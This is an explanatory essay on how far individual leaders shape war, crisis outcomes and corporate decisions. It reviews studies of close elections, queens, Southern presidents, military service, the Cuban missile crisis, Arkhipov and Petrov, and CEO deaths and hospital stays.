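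In an invented example, the older candidate wins half of 100 close elections, and 5 of the older winners and 10 of the younger ones enter a conflict. Electing the older candidate has then cut the risk from 20% to 10%. But if most of the older candidates had been foreign ministers, the cause could be their experience, and an older candidate without it might be no safer than a younger one. Political scientists often blur the distinction between the effect of electing candidates with a trait and the effect of the trait itself. Bertoli and Hazlett found inconsistent statements about it in 17 of 28 articles published in three leading journals since 2020.

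Party is another possible cause. In *Is There a War Party?*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2019) studied close presidential elections and found that right-wing winners made their countries more aggressive. Winners from a party that had been out of power made their countries much more likely to start military disputes, particularly in the first year. If younger candidates more often come from such parties, some of the apparent effect of age may be an effect of new governments. Bertoli and Hazlett reply to this kind of worry that people often want to know the combined effect, since voters have to choose a whole candidate. That is a good reply for voters, but the combined effect makes it hard to tell whether character matters.

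### Queens and Southerners

In *Queens*, Dube and Harish (2020) asked whether European states were more peaceful under women between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. Comparing all queens with all kings could mislead, because a court that expected war might have tried harder to find a male heir. So they used two family circumstances that changed the chance that a queen would take the throne. A monarch whose first child was a boy was likely to be succeeded by a king, and a court expecting war could not choose that child's sex. A monarch with a sister was more likely to be succeeded by a woman. Dube and Harish then examined whether states fought more when these circumstances favoured a queen.

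States under queens fought more than states under kings, apparently for reasons that had little to do with temperament. Single queens were more likely than single kings to be attacked, perhaps because rival rulers thought them weak. Married queens were more likely than married kings to attack others. Dube and Harish suggest that married queens could draw on their husbands' help in governing, which few kings asked of their wives. A leader's personal characteristics can therefore affect war through what other people assume about the leader or through who helps the leader rule.

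The evidence on American presidents is more directly about temperament, but who became president was further from random. About a third of presidents grew up in the South, where people put great weight on answering insults and threats, which psychologists call a culture of honour. Dafoe and Caughey (2016) argued in *Honor and War* that Southern presidents would therefore care more about a reputation for standing firm. They matched Southern presidents with others in similar circumstances, and used a test similar to Berry and Fowler's shuffling to see how often chance would produce differences as large as those they observed. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

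Voters may have preferred Southerners at times that were more dangerous. Dafoe and Caughey found no other feature of Southern presidencies that seemed to explain the pattern, but matching can only account for recorded differences. The sample is also very small. Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* points out that only 11 Southerners have been president, so two or three unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

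Dafoe and Caughey use Kennedy and Johnson as an illustration, and this comparison is less open to the objection about dangerous times. Johnson, a Texan, became president in 1963 because Kennedy was assassinated, not because a larger war was coming. He inherited most of Kennedy's advisers and the commitment to South Vietnam. But we can't tell from a single pair of presidents whether growing up in Texas was what mattered.

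It is also unclear whether the Southern pattern is a fault. A president who stands firm for longer may win more disputes but also run a greater risk of disaster in each, so winning most of them is only weak evidence that the risk was worth taking.

### Soldiers who never fought

Most of the other evidence consists of correlations, though some of it covers far more leaders. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, recorded the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. They wanted to settle an old disagreement among scholars. Some think military service teaches people to see force as a normal solution to political problems, while others think soldiers are cautious because they know the harm war does. Horowitz and Stam suggested that both could be right about different soldiers, because service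 makes leaders comfortable with force but those who see combat also learn how much harm it does.

Smaller studies of ordinary people give this idea some support, and combat does seem to change people, though not in a single direction. In an American survey that followed members of the high school class of 1965, men who had gone to Vietnam were later more sceptical of an active foreign policy than those who had served elsewhere. Retired officers who had seen combat were less sensitive to risk than other officers, but stricter about when force was justified. In Burundi, people from villages exposed to fighting were more willing to take risks and also more altruistic.

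Horowitz and Stam estimated the chance that a head of state would start at least one militarised dispute in a given year. Such a dispute involves a threat, display or use of force against another state, and most never become wars.

| Leader's background | Chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
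| Former rebel with military service but no combat | 24% |

The increase in annual risk from 12% to 18% is large enough to matter. If each year were independent, a leader who had never served would have a 40% chance of starting a dispute within four years, compared with 55% for one who had served without fighting. Leaders with service but no combat were also more likely to start wars, while former rebels were not clearly more likely to do so. Combat veterans were about as cautious as civilians on average, but in severe autocracies and military regimes they started more disputes. Horowitz and Stam think such regimes promote officers whom combat has made more aggressive, while other political systems filter them out.

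Perhaps the pattern arises because countries with dangerous neighbours produce more soldiers and also choose them as leaders. Horowitz and Stam point out that this should make combat veterans look the most warlike, since a threatened country would presumably want someone who had fought. They also found the same pattern when they compared leaders within the same country. That rules out permanent differences in how dangerous countries' surroundings are, but not the possibility that a country turns to an ex-officer when a new threat appears.

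Their toughest test used only the 102 leaders who took over by the normal procedure after a predecessor died of natural causes. Leaders with military service but no combat had about 2.9 times the odds of starting a dispute of those who had never served (95% range 1.5 to 5.6). The effect of a rebel past disappeared, although hardly any former rebels come to power this way. A natural death makes the timing of the succession random, but somebody still chose the successor, and a party worried about a neighbouring country may well have picked a former officer as deputy.

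Other parts of the theory did worse in this test. Leaders who had been on the winning side in an earlier war tended to start fewer disputes, whereas in the main analysis they tended to start more wars. In countries that had been free of disputes for five years, combat veterans were almost as likely to start one as leaders who had served without fighting. The finding that service without combat makes leaders more aggressive is therefore fairly robust, but the claim that combat cancels this effect is less so.

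### Hawks and doves

A leader's background is only a rough guide to how willing that person is to fight. The political scientists Carter and Smith tried to estimate the willingness itself from leaders' psychological traits, political orientation and life experience, drawing partly on data that Horowitz and Stam had collected with Cali Ellis. They used item response theory, a method common in educational testing, where examiners infer a student's ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. To make higher scores mean greater willingness to use force, they started Hitler at +1, the Dalai Lama at −1 and everyone else at zero, and then revised the scores to fit the data.

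*Leaders and War* gives its highest score, nearly +2, to the Greek general Georgios Kondylis and its lowest, −0.74, to Bill Clinton. Hitler, Mussolini and Tojo all score high, as expected. But Franklin Roosevelt scores as slightly more dovish than Neville Chamberlain, and Jimmy Carter is among the hawks. Carter's score would surprise most people who remember his presidency, but his having served in the navy without seeing combat may help explain it.

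The chapter then uses the scores to predict whether a leader starts a conflict in a given year, holding constant the number of neighbouring countries, great-power status and the time since the country last started one. The risk is about 3% for the most dovish leader and 6% for the most hawkish. The most hawkish leader is thus twice as likely to start a conflict, but would still start none in about 94 years out of 100. Over eight years in office, the risk would be 22% for the dove and 39% for the hawk if each year were independent. Most leaders' scores are much closer together than these two, so replacing one leader with another would usually change the risk by less.

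Selection is a serious problem. The analysis allows for a country's neighbours and its recent history but not for a threat that has just appeared, so a hawk elected because of that threat would look like its cause. Carter and Smith recognise a version of this problem and advise against using their scores to explain how wars end, because countries may put hawks in charge once the fighting has started. Many of the characteristics in the score also come from earlier research on why leaders use force, so it would be surprising if the score didn't predict conflict at all.

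### The leader on the other side

How likely a leader is to go to war may depend on who leads the other country. In *Leader similarity and international conflict*, DiLorenzo and Rooney (2025) compared the backgrounds of pairs of leaders from 1946 to 2004. Pairs with more similar backgrounds were significantly less likely to have militarised disputes, whether minor or severe. They argue that people with similar lives find it easier to trust each other, which helps them settle disagreements.

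However, similar countries tend to produce similar leaders and may also have fewer reasons to fight. DiLorenzo and Rooney adjusted for many differences between countries, including some that nobody can observe directly. A new threat could still bias the comparison. If one country responds to rising tension by appointing a general while its neighbour keeps a lawyer, the two leaders become less alike just before a conflict that the tension would have caused anyway.

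Europe's royal families provide a stronger test of whether personal ties keep the peace. *A Network of Thrones* examines what happened between 1495 and 1918 when a relative shared by two rulers died for reasons unconnected with politics. Wars became substantially more frequent and lasted longer. Tension between the two kingdoms couldn't have caused these deaths, so the objection about dangerous situations is much weaker here. Still, family ties didn't guarantee peace. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 although George V and Wilhelm II were first cousins.

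If relationships between leaders matter as well as the individuals themselves, the effect of replacing a leader depends partly on who is in power elsewhere. A leader who works well with a rival may lose that advantage when the rival leaves office.

### How close is this to character?

Age, sex, home region and military service are easy to record, but like education in the research on growth, they are not character traits. Aggression tends to decline with age, so an older candidate is slightly more likely to be a calm leader, but calm young people and reckless old ones are both common.

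Horowitz and Stam cite a 2010 doctoral thesis by Maryann Gallagher, which found that leaders who were more open to new experiences and more inclined to seek excitement took more risks in office. These traits are lasting, and a love of excitement probably makes it harder to stay steady in a crisis. But taking risks is different from having bad judgment. Horowitz and Stam say they studied how willing leaders were to take risks and left the question of how competently they took them for later.

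Any study that counts disputes has the same difficulty, because a leader may avoid war through patience or by failing to notice a threat until it is too late. Chamberlain's low score for willingness to use force fits his policy of appeasement, but it doesn't show whether that policy was wise. None of these studies measures integrity, such as whether leaders told the truth about a threat or kept an agreement that had become inconvenient.

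The evidence that leaders affect war is good. Studies of close elections and accidents of royal birth find that conflict differs with the leader, and they largely avoid the objection that countries in danger choose a certain kind of leader. How much of the difference comes from character is unknown. Yearly averages may also be a poor guide to rare moments, such as nuclear crises, when a single decision could matter more than a whole career of ordinary disputes.

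## How much has depended on one person in a crisis?

*Who Leads Matters* (Hermann, Preston and colleagues, 2001) reports that scholars of international crises have repeatedly observed decisions passing to the highest levels of government and the usual restraints on leaders weakening, even in democracies. Time is short in a crisis, few people know what is going on, and no routine fits the situation. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, usually left foreign policy to his ministers but took charge when an issue became critical to his regime. Decisions at companies can also fall to a few people, as when a handful of OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

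Good Authority, a political science site, explains that individuals matter most when several reasonable options are open, and least in routine business and in emergencies with one obvious response. It illustrates this with the political scientist Robert Jervis's example of a room on fire, where everyone runs for the door. More discretion therefore doesn't guarantee that personal differences matter more.

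How much depends on one person also varies with the leader. Hermann and colleagues distinguish leaders driven by their own goals, who treat constraints as obstacles to overcome, from leaders who find out where others stand before acting. Eisaku Sato, Japan's prime minister in the late 1960s, was so cautious that people said he would tap his way across a stone bridge. Another leader who looked for consensus might have followed the same one Sato did, whereas replacing a goal-driven leader could change policy completely.

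Crises are hard to study because there are few of them and no two are alike. The evidence also arrives late. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history, complains that before the archives opened, political science models "rushed in where angels feared to tread". With so few cases, the best we can do is take each decision separately and ask how likely the replacement would have been to take the dangerous step, and how likely that step was to end in disaster. If a is the first probability and c is the second, then the disaster risk that one person's restraint removed is

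a × c

The product is small if almost anyone would have held back, or if other people would have stopped the disaster anyway.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings with his advisers, so we know a good deal about what each of them wanted. On 16 October, the first day of meetings, Kennedy and most of the advisers favoured bombing the missiles. Towards the end of the late-morning meeting, he said that the United States would at least destroy the missiles. If he had been forced to choose that day, he would probably have ordered an air strike.

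But the Soviets didn't know that the Americans had found the missiles, which gave Kennedy nearly a week to think. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for a naval blockade, while the military chiefs still wanted to bomb. Kennedy chose the blockade, demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw the missiles, and prepared forces for an attack in case he refused.

The chiefs would have decided otherwise, and so would some of the civilians, including the vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, who would have become president if Kennedy had died. John McCone, the director of the CIA, briefed Johnson on 21 October and recorded that Johnson favoured an unannounced strike and accepted the blockade only reluctantly. Richard Nixon would have been president if he had won the 1960 election, which he lost by about 0.2 percentage points of the popular vote. Nixon later wrote that after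 the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 he had advised Kennedy to find a legal pretext and invade Cuba. He might therefore have bombed Cuba in 1962, or invaded it a year earlier, in which case the missiles would never have been placed there.

An air strike could have led to an invasion, and the Soviet forces on the island had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about, so c was probably substantial. Estimating a is much harder. Johnson might have been more cautious if the decision had been his, and Nixon would also have had a week to reconsider.

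Kennedy stood out more clearly on 27 October. Khrushchev had publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in return, and most of Kennedy's advisers opposed the trade because it would look like abandoning an ally. That day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval and killed the pilot. The advisers had agreed to respond to such an attack by bombing the anti-aircraft site. Kennedy held off, and that evening he sent his brother Robert to promise the Soviet ambassador secretly that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. The recordings are good evidence that several people in the room would have acted differently. They don't show whether the promise was necessary, since Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw before he heard about it.

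Whether replacing Khrushchev would have made war less likely depends on when he was replaced. Sending the missiles was his idea, and his colleague Anastas Mikoyan had doubts about it, so a more cautious Soviet leader in the spring might never have started the crisis. By late October, though, Khrushchev was looking for a way out, and he rejected a plea from Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Replacing him on 27 October might therefore have made war more likely.

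Two of Bob Jervis's observations support giving individuals some weight in a crisis. Officials' jobs did not predict which side they took over Cuba, and the military balance cannot explain why Soviet leaders suddenly changed their estimate of the risks the Americans would run. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo recount both observations in the collection of tributes that begins with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

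### The submarine

Four Soviet submarines, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, left for Cuba on 1 October. Heat and equipment failures made conditions on board very bad, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive (2012). On 27 October American destroyers dropped signalling charges to make one of the submarines, the B-59, surface. In the popular version of the story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, refused. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world."

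The record is less clear. Arkhipov's only known public account is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. He recalled that when the submarine surfaced at night, American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it, dazzled the captain, Savitsky, with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells. Arkhipov said that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or past it. He didn't say that Savitsky had given such an order, and he left out his own role. But Arkhipov was angry that a journalist had revealed the incident and thought the story defamed the Soviet forces, so he had a reason to play the incident down.

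Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines and did not witness the incident, gave a more detailed account in a 2012 interview. He said Savitsky thought war had begun and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

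Three officers who were on the B-59 also described an order to prepare the torpedo. But as Peace News points out, all three placed it before the submarine surfaced and said that Savitsky then changed his mind. None of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Perhaps Savitsky lost his temper twice, or decades of retelling have merged two events. The report the commanders drafted in December 1962 doesn't mention any incident, though they may have wanted to hide it.

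It is also unclear how many people had to agree to fire. Peace News says Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers. The National Security Archive says the captain was certainly authorised to use his weapons in war, and Savitsky apparently thought he was at war.

Arkhipov was chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade, and without him, nobody on the tower might have had the standing to call Captain Savitsky back. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a launch without Arkhipov was 20%, and the chance that a nuclear attack on American ships would have led to nuclear war was 50%. His presence then removed a 10% risk of nuclear war. If Savitsky would have calmed down on his own 99 times out of 100, the figure falls to 0.5%, which is still very large for one man's conduct over a few minutes. We can't tell from the documents which figure is closer to the truth.

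### The false alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre, judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he did so because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. In the usual telling, which Russia Matters repeats, the natural response to the alarm would have been a Soviet counter-strike.

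Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes this on his site Russian Forces (2022). In his account, several things would still have had to go wrong if Petrov had confirmed the alarm:

1. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would all have had to accept it. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake.
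2. If none did, the General Staff and the political leaders could have issued a preliminary command, which would have made the nuclear forces ready to retaliate.
3. No missile would have left its silo until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, because Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and then respond.

Bruce Blair, an expert on Cold War nuclear strategy, took the opposite view. The encyclopedia entry *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that leaders who were told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's account of the procedures seems the better guide because it gives much more detail about how the system worked, but Blair's argument is about how frightened people behave, and they might not follow rules written in peacetime. Podvig himself says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov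 had kept silent or confirmed the alarm.

Accounts differ even on what Petrov did. A press account reproduced by the National Security Archive says he decided not to notify his superiors. According to Podvig, the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, so keeping quiet would not have stopped it, and Petrov called the next command centre to insist that it was false. That took courage, because the system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment.

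Another officer might not have made the same call. Petrov later said that his colleagues were career soldiers trained to obey orders, while he had a civilian education. Still, an attack of only five missiles would have looked odd to anyone on duty, and armed forces screen people for such posts partly to ensure that every officer is reliable. If half of Petrov's colleagues would have confirmed the alarm, but only one confirmed alarm in a thousand would have led to a launch, his judgment removed a 1 in 2,000 risk of a launch. These numbers are also invented, but they show how Petrov could have behaved admirably, and differently from his colleagues, without having saved the world.

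### Why near misses mislead

A crisis is recorded as a near miss rather than a war only if somebody held back, so near misses can't show what happens when the person in charge does not. Chatham House, a British policy institute, compared the 1983 false alarm with a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow later that year and a Norwegian rocket launch in 1995. The comparison can show how international tension affects misperception, but it has the same limit, because none of the three led to a missile attack.

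The cases people remember are also a skewed sample. False alarms "happened all the time", Podvig writes, and most are obscure, presumably because someone dismissed them without drama. An alarm becomes famous when there is an individual to admire. If nine out of ten officers would have dismissed the same alarm, whichever of the nine was on duty will look like the man who prevented a war, although his replacement would almost certainly have done the same.

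The selection can also hide how much individuals matter, because character may do as much to cause near misses as to end them. We remember Arkhipov for calming Savitsky, but in Ketov's version a steadier captain would not have needed calming.

### A new leader in the same world

Jervis proposed testing whether a leader matters by checking whether policy changes when a new leader takes over and the country's external circumstances stay much the same. If it does, the next step is to ask whether the person who nearly got the job would have changed it too. In *President Trump and IR Theory* (Jervis, 2017), he called the election of Donald Trump an unusually good experiment because Trump's stated views were so far from those of earlier presidents. Ordinary handovers had often changed little. Dwight Eisenhower campaigned on rolling back communism but kept the existing policy of containment. US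 foreign policy changed more between George W. Bush's early and later years in office than it did when Barack Obama succeeded him.

Four years later, *The Trump Experiment Revisited* (Jervis, 2021) found that Trump had changed some policies and failed to change others. He imposed tariffs and restricted immigration against the wishes of powerful business interests, and he left the nuclear agreement with Iran. Hillary Clinton would hardly have done the same had she won. But Trump failed to improve relations with Russia, partly because Congress passed sanctions by majorities too large for him to veto, and his own officials apparently talked him out of abandoning NATO. Jervis found that Trump had the most influence where he cared strongly, had appointed people who agreed with him, and could act by signing something or refusing to do something. Choices in a crisis often meet the last condition,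 as when Kennedy could leave the anti-aircraft site alone without anyone's help.

The test works less well for crises, because the new leader and the new situation often arrive together. Winston Churchill became prime minister on 10 May 1940, the day Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, so either event could have caused a change in British policy that month. Jervis was also sceptical about the wider question. Casler and Yarhi-Milo report that in a review of American presidents after the Cold War, he concluded that differences between them do not clearly explain much of US foreign policy.

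### Leaders who got around the filter

Churchill is better compared with Lord Halifax, his foreign secretary, than with his predecessor. Halifax had been the most likely alternative prime minister, and in late May 1940 he wanted to find out whether Italy could broker acceptable peace terms. Churchill refused. The two men sat in the same war cabinet and had the same information, so the difference between them is about as clear as any we can find in history. We still can't be sure that Halifax would have accepted whatever terms Hitler offered.

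Mukunda cites Churchill as an example of the good that unfiltered leaders can do and Woodrow Wilson as an example of the harm. Wilson had been a university president and had spent only two years in elected office before becoming president of the United States. When the Senate would accept the Treaty of Versailles only with reservations, he told his supporters to vote against it, and the United States never joined the League of Nations. Mukunda argues that the people who might have been president instead would have made radically different decisions. But Wilson had suffered a severe stroke in October 1919, a month before the first vote, so illness may explain part of his refusal.

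Mukunda also tested the theory on historians' rankings of American presidents. He classed presidents as unfiltered if they had spent less than eight years in national politics before taking office. Whitford and Elkind (2012), in *Does experience really count for leaders?*, report that seven of the ten highest-ranked presidents were unfiltered, including Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, as were eight of the ten lowest-ranked, including Warren Harding and Andrew Johnson. These counts are weak evidence for the theory unless unfiltered presidents were rarer in the middle of the ranking, but Mukunda's statistical test found that their performance varied more than that of filtered presidents.

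The test has other weaknesses. Historians may give extreme grades to presidents who faced extreme events, and voters may be more willing to gamble on an outsider when the country is in trouble, so a crisis could explain both why an outsider was elected and why historians graded him as they did. The eight-year rule is also crude, because it classes Eisenhower and Ulysses Grant as unfiltered although each had risen to the top of an army, and Mukunda regards armies as strict filters.

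The Cuban missile crisis is a difficult case for Mukunda's theory. Kennedy and Nixon had each spent about fourteen years in Congress or the vice-presidency, so by his rule both were filtered, and it should hardly have mattered which of them was president. Either Nixon would have behaved much as Kennedy did, or a crisis can make even small differences between filtered leaders important. The transcripts give some support to the second possibility, since the advisers were also experienced and carefully selected, yet they disagreed about whether to start bombing.

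The theory is of limited help in choosing leaders. Mukunda concedes in his chapter *The Tragedy—and Potential Triumph—of Leadership* that the best and worst leaders can look very similar beforehand and that much the same processes produce both. Picking an outsider is a gamble that may be worth taking when the insiders' policy is sure to fail.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 came closer to a fair comparison, because the same virus reached almost every country within a few months and the results varied widely. *Populism and COVID-19* (2021), by the political scientist Michael Bayerlein and four colleagues, used weekly data from 42 countries to compare populist governments with others during 2020. Excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, was 10 percentage points higher under populist governments, or about double the level elsewhere. In a country that normally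 has 100,000 deaths a year, that would be about 10,000 more deaths. Bayerlein and colleagues think that populists adopted weaker measures and made citizens less careful by playing down the danger.

The gap is large, but countries don't choose populists at random. Voters who distrust experts may be more likely both to elect a populist and to ignore health advice, whoever is in office. Populist and other governments also inherited different hospitals, age structures and levels of crowding, and the virus reached some places earlier than others. Weekly data doesn't solve this, because 52 weeks under one government are still evidence about only one government.

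Populism is a political style rather than a character trait. It sets ordinary people against an elite, and an honest, steady person can hold populist views. To find out whether judgment or integrity saved lives, researchers would have to measure those qualities in leaders before 2020 and compare similar countries, ideally ones where an election had been close.

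## Do the heads of companies change what their companies do?

Researchers have far more cases to study with companies than with nuclear crises, because thousands of companies publish accounts every year and replace their heads from time to time. They can also study a company's performance, usually its profit as a share of its assets, separately from its choices, such as how much it invests, how much it borrows and whether it buys other companies. Berry and Fowler's shuffling test found little sign that the heads of large American companies affect performance, but a chief executive can change what a company does without changing how much it earns.

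Suppose one chief executive earns a steady 8% a year on the company's assets. Another gambles, earning 12% in nine years out of ten and losing 28% in the tenth. Both average 8%, so a study of average returns would find no difference between them, although one runs a much more dangerous company. Over five years, the gambler has a 59% chance of avoiding a bad year and looking like the better manager. If the gamble endangers people outside the company, that danger may never appear in the accounts.

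The economists Schoar and Zuo found a milder version of this among real chief executives. Those who had started their careers during a recession spent less on equipment and research, borrowed less and ran companies with steadier share prices. Their companies' return on assets was similar to that of other companies. Nobody chooses to start work in a recession, but cautious companies may prefer to hire cautious people, which may explain part of the pattern.

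### Following managers from job to job

Researchers can separate a manager's influence from the company's by following the same person across different companies. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed slightly over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Only 117 of them moved from one chief executive job to another. The rest included finance chiefs and division heads. If companies borrow unusually heavily whenever a particular manager works there, that manager may have a lasting preference for debt.

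For each kind of decision, they estimated

y = α + γ + βX + λ + ε

where y is, for example, a company's debt in a given year, α is what is normal for that year, γ is what is normal for that company, X is the company's current circumstances, such as its size and cash flow, λ is the effect of its managers, and ε is chance. They then measured how much of the variation in y the equation explained with and without λ.

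| Outcome | Explained without managers | Adding chief executives | Adding all top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Ability to cover interest payments | 31% | 31% | 41% |
| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Research spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |

Managers mattered more for some decisions than for others, and other executives sometimes mattered more than the chief executive. Taking managers into account helped explain companies' acquisitions, and most of that improvement came from division heads and operations chiefs. Finance chiefs had the strongest effect on interest cover.

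Some of the differences between managers were large. The average company made about 0.8 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 75th percentile added about 0.4 to that, while one at the 25th percentile subtracted about 0.5. Return on assets averaged 16%, and managers at those percentiles for that measure raised or lowered it by 3 percentage points. These figures probably exaggerate the true differences, because luck spreads out the estimates.

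Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether managers behaved similarly at their next company. Each extra acquisition a year at a manager's first company was associated with about half an extra one a year at the second. For cash holdings, the figure was about three-quarters. Both relationships disappeared when the researchers reran the test as if each manager had joined the second company three years early, so the changes came after the manager arrived.

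That still doesn't show that the manager caused them. A board may decide to grow by buying competitors and then look for someone who has done it before. The runner-up would have had similar experience and bought the same competitors. The timing test can't rule this out if the board waits for the new manager before going ahead. Bertrand and Schoar accept that companies don't hire at random and say they are not estimating a causal effect.

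### Departures that nobody planned

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) tried to get around this problem by looking at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans. It tested whether company policies changed unusually after these departures, much as Jones and Olken had tested whether growth changed unusually after a ruler's death. The policies changed no more than usual. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and included deaths, departures because of ill health and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirements. It found no significant abnormal change in investment, asset growth, debt or profitability.

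Policies did change unusually sharply after other departures, such as dismissals. Fee and colleagues also concluded that managers do not carry styles from one employer to the next, and that the standard statistical test for such styles is unsuitable. In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to reproduce Bertrand and Schoar's results and generally got weaker ones.

Companies may change little after a chief executive dies because a board that was happy with the late chief executive will probably look for someone similar, so the lack of change doesn't show that chief executives are interchangeable. A board that replaces its chief executive because it wants a new direction looks for someone different. Fee and colleagues found that the changes after these planned departures were larger when the company had a deeper pool of candidates. If any competent manager could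 carry out the board's plan, the size of the pool should hardly matter. They therefore think that some managers' styles do affect what companies do, and that boards choose chief executives with this in mind.

On this reading, who runs a company matters, but the board decides how much one head will differ from the next. The result may not apply to a company whose head controls the board.

### How much is luck?

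Management researchers have mostly used a different method, variance decomposition. They take the profits of many companies over many years and divide the variation into shares due to the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. The chief executive's share is called the "CEO effect". Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, asked how large this share would have to be to be too large to explain by chance.

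Short terms make luck look like skill here too, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose a company's profits vary at random for n years, while k equally good chief executives come and go. If we give each of them their own average, those averages will appear to explain, on average,

(k − 1)/(n − 1)

of the variation. With four chief executives in 20 years, this is 3/19, or 16%. With eight it is 37%, although none of them made any difference.

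Bertrand and Schoar's percentages include a standard correction for this, but the correction assumes that luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next. It therefore doesn't account for the long booms that made even Berry and Fowler's shuffled mayors look important.

Fitza studied the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012 and, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2015), concluded that most of the performance credited to chief executives could be due to chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, replied that Fitza's method greatly overstates the role of luck and that a more advanced one finds a real effect. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that the advanced methods don't remove the problem under realistic assumptions about how chance affects profits. Berry and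 Fowler's test, which allows for runs of luck, supports Fitza's view of the heads of large companies.

Share prices let researchers estimate a chief executive's effect on a company without waiting years for profits to change. If investors expect the successor to be as good as the chief executive who has just died, the price should hardly move. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. The 2024 version reports that the deaths of old chief executives tended to raise the value of their companies. The market's reactions also predicted later changes in operating performance, so investors seem to have had some idea of who was good at the job. Jenter and colleagues conclude that chief executives matter but that many of them reduce the value of their companies.

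*What death can tell*, another study of share prices after sudden deaths, estimates the standard deviation of skill among executives at 5.6% of a company's value. This is an upper limit, because the method counts every unusual price movement after a death as a difference in skill. For a company worth $100 billion, 5.6% is $5.6 billion, so an effect can be valuable to shareholders but too small to see in a few years of profits.

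### Chief executives in hospital

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) examines hospital stays, which are more common than deaths. It combines Danish records of who ran each company and how long that person spent in hospital, covering 12,753 companies from 1996 to 2012. It then compares each company's results when its head was ill with its results under the same head at other times. A ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profit as a share of assets by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment fell too, and financial distress became more likely. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

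People stay off work long after they leave hospital, which makes the size of the effect less surprising. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who spent none.

A failing company might make its head ill, or a head might put off treatment until business was slow. But Bennedsen and colleagues found similar results for illnesses that doctors don't link to stress, and for the deadliest diseases, which few people would delay treating.

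The study is therefore good evidence that companies do worse when their chief executive is away. But it doesn't compare the chief executive with the runner-up for the job, so it could still make no difference which of them was chosen.

### When founders die

Founders may be harder to replace. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), Becker and Hvide studied nearly 1,500 founders who died. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the founders came from a database of 73,000 Norwegian companies started between 1999 and 2015, and each had initially owned at least 10% of their company. Small companies often closed after the death. Larger ones tended to survive but grew much less, with sales about 60% lower on average.

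*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), an earlier working paper with a smaller sample, explains the method. Becker and Hvide paired each of 205 companies whose majority owner had died with a similar company, started in the same year, whose owner had not. The two groups performed alike until the year before the death. Becker and Hvide expected the companies that lost their owners to dip and then recover, but they had still not recovered four or five years later. The losses were larger in industries with educated founders, high research spending and fast growth.

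Losing any chief executive is disruptive, so Becker and Hvide also compared chief executives who had founded their companies with those who hadn't. Founders' deaths did much more damage. This is good evidence that founders are hard to replace, but not that one founder would have made different choices from another. A founder's contacts and knowledge of the product would be hard to replace whatever the founder's temperament.

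*Early Joiners and Startup Performance* examines premature deaths at American startups and finds that losing an early employee shrinks a company about as much as losing a founder, although the company is less likely to fail.

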